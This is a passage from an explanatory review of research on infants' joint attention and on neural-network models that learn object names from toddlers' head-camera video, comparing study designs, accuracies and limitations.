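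Their gaze definition, taken from the 2019 study, required both partners to look at the same toy for at least half a second. The social definition required one partner to invite attention, the other to respond, and the first to acknowledge the response. Each step had to follow the previous one within five seconds, and the whole episode had to last at least three. Episodes around naming averaged 3 seconds by the gaze definition and 29 seconds by the social one. Mothers named toys 634 times. Joint attention occurred by both definitions on 116 of those occasions, by only the gaze definition on 84, and by only the social definition on 186.

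Sander and colleagues then predicted how many words the children could say at 15 months, starting from the words each child already said at 12 months and how often the mother named toys. Adding either kind of joint attention improved the prediction, but the social kind improved it far more. When they included both kinds, the gaze measures no longer helped.

The advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The analysis treated each of the 395 words on the checklist as a separate observation, so 39 children became more than 15,000 data points, which makes modest differences look overwhelming. When the researchers tested their predictions on children they had left out, the social version explained 62% of the variation on average and the gaze version 57%. They also coded gaze from ordinary video and dropped 41 pairs because they could not see enough of where someone was looking. Missing gaze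 data would hurt a definition based entirely on gaze more than one that can use other evidence.

It is also unclear which part of the social definition helped. Sander and colleagues point out that it counts touching and pointing as well as looking, and that its three-second minimum requires something like sustained attention. Yu and Smith could accept both as reasons for its success. To show that awareness of sharing matters in itself, researchers would have to compare episodes with and without signs of awareness, matched for length and hand actions.

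Perapoch Amadó and colleagues looked for such signs by filming 24 infants of 5 months and 24 of 15 months playing at a table with their mothers in London. The older infants and their mothers shared attention more often and for longer, and took the lead more equally, so the equal partnership in Yu and Smith's recordings seems to develop during the first year or so. The older infants also looked at their mothers more often, as we would expect if they were starting to share attention deliberately. But those looks made little difference to how joint attention began or unfolded, which favours Yu and Smith's account.

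### Books, kitchens and eye contact

Parents and toddlers have less to do with their hands when reading a picture book than when playing at a toy table, so they point instead. In a recent study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which Oppenheimer describes, Yu and colleagues put eye trackers on parents and toddlers as they read together. The child's own pointing did more than the parent's to organise attention and narrow down what a word could mean. Children also learned words more efficiently when they led. Yu had noticed at home, in recordings from his own babies' heads, that the babies often couldn't see what he was pointing at.

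Zhang, Sander and colleagues, in *The Roles of Speech Complexity and Pointing Gesture in Guiding Children's Attention*, recorded 16 children aged 18 to 24 months reading picture books with a parent. The average page showed five or six objects, and while an object was being named, children spent 27% of the time looking at it. Children looked more at the named object when sentences were simple, but when the researchers separated the child's gestures from the parent's, this held only when the child was pointing.

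As in the toy studies, the child's interest could explain both results. A child who points at a duck is already interested in it, and a parent who sees the child point is likely to say "a duck!"

Two papers from 2026 extend this research, according to *How Children Learn from Everyday Life*, a digest by Pupil Labs, which makes the eye trackers. Yu, Brianna Kaplan, Sara Schroer and Mary Hayhoe analysed a large set of recordings made with three kinds of eye tracker. Infants again followed hands and rarely looked at faces, and they led shared attention about as often as they followed. The finding therefore does not depend on one device, but all the sessions were free play, so they don't show whether it holds in other activities.

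Kaplan, Claire Monroy and Yu studied parents preparing food with their infants, aged 12 to 25 months, nearby. The infants kept watching despite the toys around them, and they watched longest when the parent's action had a visible result, such as spreading jelly. This fits the idea that hands at work attract infants' eyes even when nobody is trying to play with them. But infants paid even more attention when the parent also spoke and made eye contact, so the parent's face had some influence too.

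Laboratory tests of gaze following are harder to reconcile with the play studies. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* lists several studies in which infants who followed an adult's gaze better in such tests had larger vocabularies months later. Suarez Rivera gave nine-month-olds both a laboratory test and a free-play session, and concluded that the two did not measure the same process. She argues that the laboratory test may miss what happens in everyday life, and that its link with vocabulary is only a correlation. But the links between play and vocabulary are also correlations, so these findings do not show whether gaze following in the laboratory test or behavior during play matters more for learning words.

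Eyes may also help infants in a way unrelated to finding an object. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Nature Communications*, with infants in the UK and Singapore. The results suggest that a speaker's direct gaze affects which words infants learn. When the adult made eye contact, the adult's brain activity better predicted the infant's activity a moment later, and the researchers think this coupling may be part of how gaze helps. Here the gaze signals to the infant that the speech is meant for them. Yu and Smith's recordings concern how infants find out which toy a parent is looking at. An infant could use the parent's hands for that and still learn more from someone who looks them in the eye.

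## Computational models trained on what infants see

The play studies could not separate the effect of a clear view from the effect of a child's interest in a toy. Interest cannot affect an artificial neural network, so if a network learns better from a toddler's view than from a parent's view of the same play, the reason must lie in the images.

In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall, Smith and Yu (2018) compared toddlers' and parents' views of toys as training data for computational models. They recorded 26 toddler-parent pairs, all wearing eye trackers, in a room with 24 toys scattered on the floor. They kept only the frames in which the wearer was looking at a toy, about 258,000 from the toddlers and 217,000 from the parents, and coders noted which toy it was. Because human vision is sharp only at the centre, software blurred each image increasingly with distance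 from the point of gaze. It then cropped the image to the area around that point.

The researchers trained some networks to identify the toy from the toddlers' images and others from the parents' images. They then tested all the networks on the same 3,072 photographs of the toys against a black background. The networks trained on toddlers' images scored higher, whether the images covered a narrow area around the gaze or the camera's whole view.

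Most toys that parents looked at filled less than 10% of the view, while many that toddlers looked at filled more than 20%. To test whether size mattered, Bambach and colleagues split 10,000 of the toddlers' frames into two halves, one in which the toy filled 6.8% of the view on average and one in which it filled 19.6%. Networks trained on the larger toys did better, probably because those images kept more detail. Toddlers also saw each toy in more varied ways than parents did. Networks learned more from varied views than from similar ones, but they learned most from a random sample of the toddlers' views, which mixed the two.

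Coders identified every toy, so none of this involved words. Bambach and colleagues used the networks to measure how much information the images contained, not to model how children learn.

### Learning names from toy play

In *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020), Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Yu, replaced the coders' labels with the names parents said. They used 212 minutes of play by 34 parent-toddler pairs with the same 24 toys. The toddlers were 15 to 24 months old, and their parents produced 1,459 naming events.

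For each naming event, the researchers took the 90 frames that the child's camera recorded in the three seconds from the start of the utterance. They blurred the parts of each frame away from the child's point of gaze and labelled the frame with the name the parent had said, whether or not that toy was in view. They then trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to produce the name from the frame. The test again used clean photographs, and guessing would give the right name one time in 24, or about 4%.

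For each frame, the network gives each of the 24 names a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the name the parent said. Suppose, for illustration, that parents said "car" in 40% of the frames that showed the toy car up close, and each other name in no more than 5%. Training pushes the network's probabilities towards those proportions. Through this form of cross-situational learning, the network should come to answer "car" when shown a clean photograph of the car, even though most of the labels on its car pictures were wrong.

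| Training material compared | Accuracy with the first | Accuracy with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Child's view or parent's view, 200 naming events | 16.1% | 8.3% |
| Sustained or distributed attention | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| Sustained attention on the named toy or on another toy | 39.3% | 8.4% |
| Named toy large or small in view | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| Large or small, sustained attention only | 24.3% | 12.2% |
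| Large or small, distributed attention only | 17.1% | 12.9% |

With more than 200 naming events, the networks trained on the child's view kept improving, while those trained on the parent's view did not. The words were the same in both cases, so the advantage came from what the child's camera recorded.

Tsutsui and colleagues counted attention as sustained if the child looked at a single toy for more than 60% of the frames. Attention was sustained in 750 naming events, but in 298 of them the child was looking at a toy other than the one named. The network was more accurate when trained on 298 events with the right toy than when trained on all 750. Mixing right and wrong pairings therefore did not help this network, although Yu and colleagues later suggested that such a mixture might help a learner. The result suggests that sustained attention during naming might predict later vocabulary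 because looking steadily at the named toy provides better images to learn from.

The size result matches the 2012 study, and a network's bias toward certain toys cannot explain it. But Tsutsui and colleagues split the naming events at the median toy size, 6% of the view, rather than enlarging any toys, so events with large toys may have differed in other ways. In particular, the large toys may also have been sharper, because a child is more likely to be looking at a toy that is large in view, and the blurring kept whatever the child looked at sharp.

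The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing sizes within each kind of attention. It is unclear how well this worked, because they describe the sustained-attention comparison once as covering sustained attention to any toy and once as covering only sustained attention to the named toy. The accuracies fit the first description better, since 298 events with attention on the named toy had already produced 39.3% accuracy. If the first description is right, many of the small toys were ones the child was ignoring while looking at something else, and the 12-point gap reflects where the child was looking as well as size. The gap under distributed attention was only four points.

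### What "from scratch" leaves out

Tsutsui and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that it would not have to learn basic visual features from the children's video. Bambach and colleagues had done the same. The network had therefore already been trained extensively to tell objects apart before it was trained on the toys. Tsutsui and colleagues say that their model learned the names "from scratch", which is accurate in the sense that it started without any links between the toys and their names.

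People also did part of the learner's job by transcribing the speech, finding the utterances that contained a toy's name and reducing each one to that name. Parents produced about 15.5 utterances a minute, of which 4.8 named a toy. The network never had to filter out the other two thirds, or learn that "helmet" is the useful part of "that's a helmet".

Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2023), in *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision*, raise similar objections to earlier models that learned words from toddlers' head cameras. The 2020 model still shows that the pairing of names and views in toy play contains enough information to learn from. Other researchers' work with recordings of everyday life made it clearer how much the model relies on prior visual knowledge.

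### One child's recordings

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of head-camera video that a family recorded at home when their child was between 6 and 25 months old. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking time. They paired 37,500 transcribed utterances with frames from the same moments, without selecting utterances that named something in view. The visual part of their model had learned only from this child's video.

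The model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. Training increases the similarity between a frame and the utterance that came with it, and reduces its similarity to other utterances. With three utterances, the quantity to reduce for one frame is

−log [ exp(*s*₁/τ) / (exp(*s*₁/τ) + exp(*s*₂/τ) + exp(*s*₃/τ)) ]

where *s*₁ is the frame's similarity to its own utterance, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are its similarities to the other two, and τ controls how sharply differences count. If the similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and τ is 0.07, the fraction in brackets is 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. If all three similarities are equal, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. Training also does this in the other direction, from each utterance to the frames. The word "ball" gradually moves closer to pictures of balls because they turn up together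 more often than chance would produce.

In the test, the model received a word and chose among four images, so guessing would score 25%. On frames from the child's own recordings, covering 22 categories, it scored 61.6%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the pairings of frames and utterances before training, the score fell to 26.7%. On photographs of 64 categories of object against a white background, the model scored 34.7%, so what it had learned carried over to new examples only a little.

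Some of the model's mistakes came from the child's particular experiences. People mostly said "hand" while this child was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to sand.

### How often speech matches the view

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children, using software to transcribe the speech. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 categories that all three children had encountered. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. More elaborate ways of processing the sentences did not consistently improve the scores. Using about three and a half times as much video from the original child raised the score on the 22 original categories only from 57% to 63%.

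After watching some of the recordings, Vong and Lake suspected that one child's result was the weakest because that child's parents often talked to each other about things outside the camera's view.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured how often what infants hear matches what they see. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to score how well each utterance in 325 hours of home video from 19 children aged 5 to 36 months matched the frames recorded as it was spoken. They also asked 80 people to match utterances to frames, and people did better on the pairs that CLIP had scored highly. On average, 12.6% of utterances matched the view well, with around 16% in some families and 8% in others.

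These figures are rough. In a kitchen scene, "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high although no fork was visible, and CLIP ignored anything near the edge of the picture. But much of the speech clearly had nothing to do with what was in view, such as a promise that the child would see lots of cows in Ohio.

A simulation by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggests that a twofold difference in the amount of naming could matter a great deal. They generated images of a virtual toddler turning toys in its hands, with other toys scattered behind, and paired them with sentences from real parents' speech. To match observations of real play, a sentence named a toy in one frame out of ten, and half the time it named the toy the virtual toddler was holding. Training on these sentences made the model better at sorting unfamiliar toys into categories. When the researchers varied the amount of naming,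 doubling or halving it changed the result most around the realistic values. They measured how well the model could categorise objects by sight, not how many words it knew.

### Forty-eight children and two kinds of vision

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test so far in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*. They used 2,441 hours of home video from 48 children, which gave about 1.7 million frame-utterance pairs. The recordings come from BabyView, a growing collection of head-camera video. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) had already reported that models trained on this collection did worse than models trained on curated data, especially in vision.

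Frank and colleagues therefore separated learning to see from learning words. They trained the visual part of the model first, then froze it so that only the links between words and images could change. In one version of the model, the visual part had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and in the other, only from the children's video. Both versions then learned words from the same recordings, through the same kind of training as Vong and colleagues' model.

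On a four-choice test with photographs of 60 common objects, the best model with internet-trained vision scored 81.6%. Models whose vision was trained on the children's video scored far lower at every amount of training, although with enough data they were clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. The internet-trained model also scored higher on a second test made from BabyView's own head-camera frames, using videos the researchers had left out of the word training because they were mostly not in English. On the first test, it might have had an advantage because the internet images resembled the test photographs.

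Both vision models could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly without words, but the weaker one fell behind when it had to connect words with the cluttered scenes in the children's recordings. This suggests that the difficulty lies in picking the relevant object out of a scene, a problem Smith and Yu think toddlers reduce by holding things close. Frank and colleagues instead connect the result to the older argument that children need to know that words name whole objects and that objects of one kind tend to share a shape. Good visual representations might supply that knowledge, and children might learn these representations or partly inherit them.

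Frank and colleagues next used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to judge whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame paired with it. Gemini classified about 10% of the pairs as matching, though a check against human ratings suggested that the true share was nearer 16%. Training the best model on the matching pairs alone raised its score from 81.6% to 88.8%. Accuracy fell dramatically when they removed the matching pairs from the training data, but rose slightly when they instead removed the same number of non-matching pairs with sentences of similar length and equally common nouns.

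So a small share of what children hear contained most of the useful information, and the rest mostly hindered learning. Any theory in which children learn names by seeing the thing named would predict something like this. The selection is more closely related to Smith and Yu's work because the instructions told Gemini to rate prominent, central objects highest and small or partly hidden ones lower. But the cutoff included many less prominent objects too, and the analysis did not separate size from visibility. The selection also relied on Gemini's existing knowledge of what the words meant, which a child learning them lacks.

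### Learning curves unlike children's

To compare the models with children, Frank and colleagues converted the amount of training into time, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour. On that scale, the full 2,441 hours equal about seven months of waking life. They estimated children's scores from parents' reports of which words their children knew, assuming a child would choose correctly for known words and guess for the others. A child who knew half the words would therefore score 62.5%.

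The models began to learn from small amounts of data and improved gradually. One-year-olds knew few of the words, despite having more hours of experience than any of the models, and then learned very quickly during their second year. The comparison is loose because the models' curves show the effect of having more data, not a single model's development, but the difference in shape is still large. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's memory, attention, vision and social understanding may all be improving during that year.

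Toddlers also become much better at handling objects in that year, which would fit Smith and Yu's account. Tan and colleagues found no clear increase with age in how often parents' words match what the child sees. Training separate models on recordings from different ages might show whether the views themselves become easier to learn from.

### Models that cannot choose their view

The models support two parts of Smith and Yu's account. Toddlers' views during toy play are better for learning about objects than their parents' views are, and a learner can learn many object names from repeated pairings of words and scenes, without rules about what words mean. The second result holds at home as well as in the laboratory, but it depends heavily on the learner already seeing well.

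Frank and colleagues' results need not conflict with those of Bambach and colleagues, who found toddlers' images to be especially good training material. Bambach and colleagues compared toddlers' images with parents' images, not with internet photographs, and kept only the moments when the child was looking at a toy. The home recordings include everything in front of the camera and do not show where the child was looking, so much of the selecting that toddlers do with their eyes is missing from the data.

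The models also cannot test the part of the account that concerns action. A toddler who wants a better look at a toy picks it up and turns it, whereas a model receives only what the camera recorded. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefits from the child's actions, attention and social engagement without doing any of these things itself. A model can show that the images resulting from a child's choices are useful, but not whether making those choices helps the child learn, for instance because the child was curious about the toy or expected to see something.

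Neural networks' success with large, clear images does not show that toddlers depend on such images. A network may need a toy to be large because its images lose detail when software shrinks them. Schroer and Yu also found no reliable link between a toy's size in view and whether toddlers learned its name.

### Yu on toddlers, machines and robots

In Oppenheimer's November 2026 article, Yu argues that action largely explains why toddlers need so little data. Yu says a child who has played with a toy police car can immediately recognise a real one on the street, whereas a system might learn to recognise cars from thousands of labelled pictures. According to the article, large language models train on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child ever hears. Researchers call the toddler's approach "embodied inference", meaning that children use their bodies, attention and social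 interactions to make the learning problem easier.

This is Yu's view of how much data different learners need, not of what current AI systems can do once they have it. Labels are also less central than the car example suggests, because the vision component of Frank and colleagues' models learned from internet images without them. It did need 1.7 billion images, however. At one image per second and 4,000 waking hours a year, a child would take about 118 years to see that many.

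Yu now helps lead a $30 million National Science Foundation center, headed by UT Austin, that will study how people and robots adapt to each other as they live and work together. Yu runs its test sites, which will include homes, dormitories, cafes, a museum, a rehabilitation hospital and residences for older people. One aim is to find out whether what Yu has learned from children can help robots learn from their surroundings. Robots would also allow an experiment that recordings do not, in which one robot chooses what to pick up and look at, and a second learns from the same images without having chosen them, using only the first one's video.
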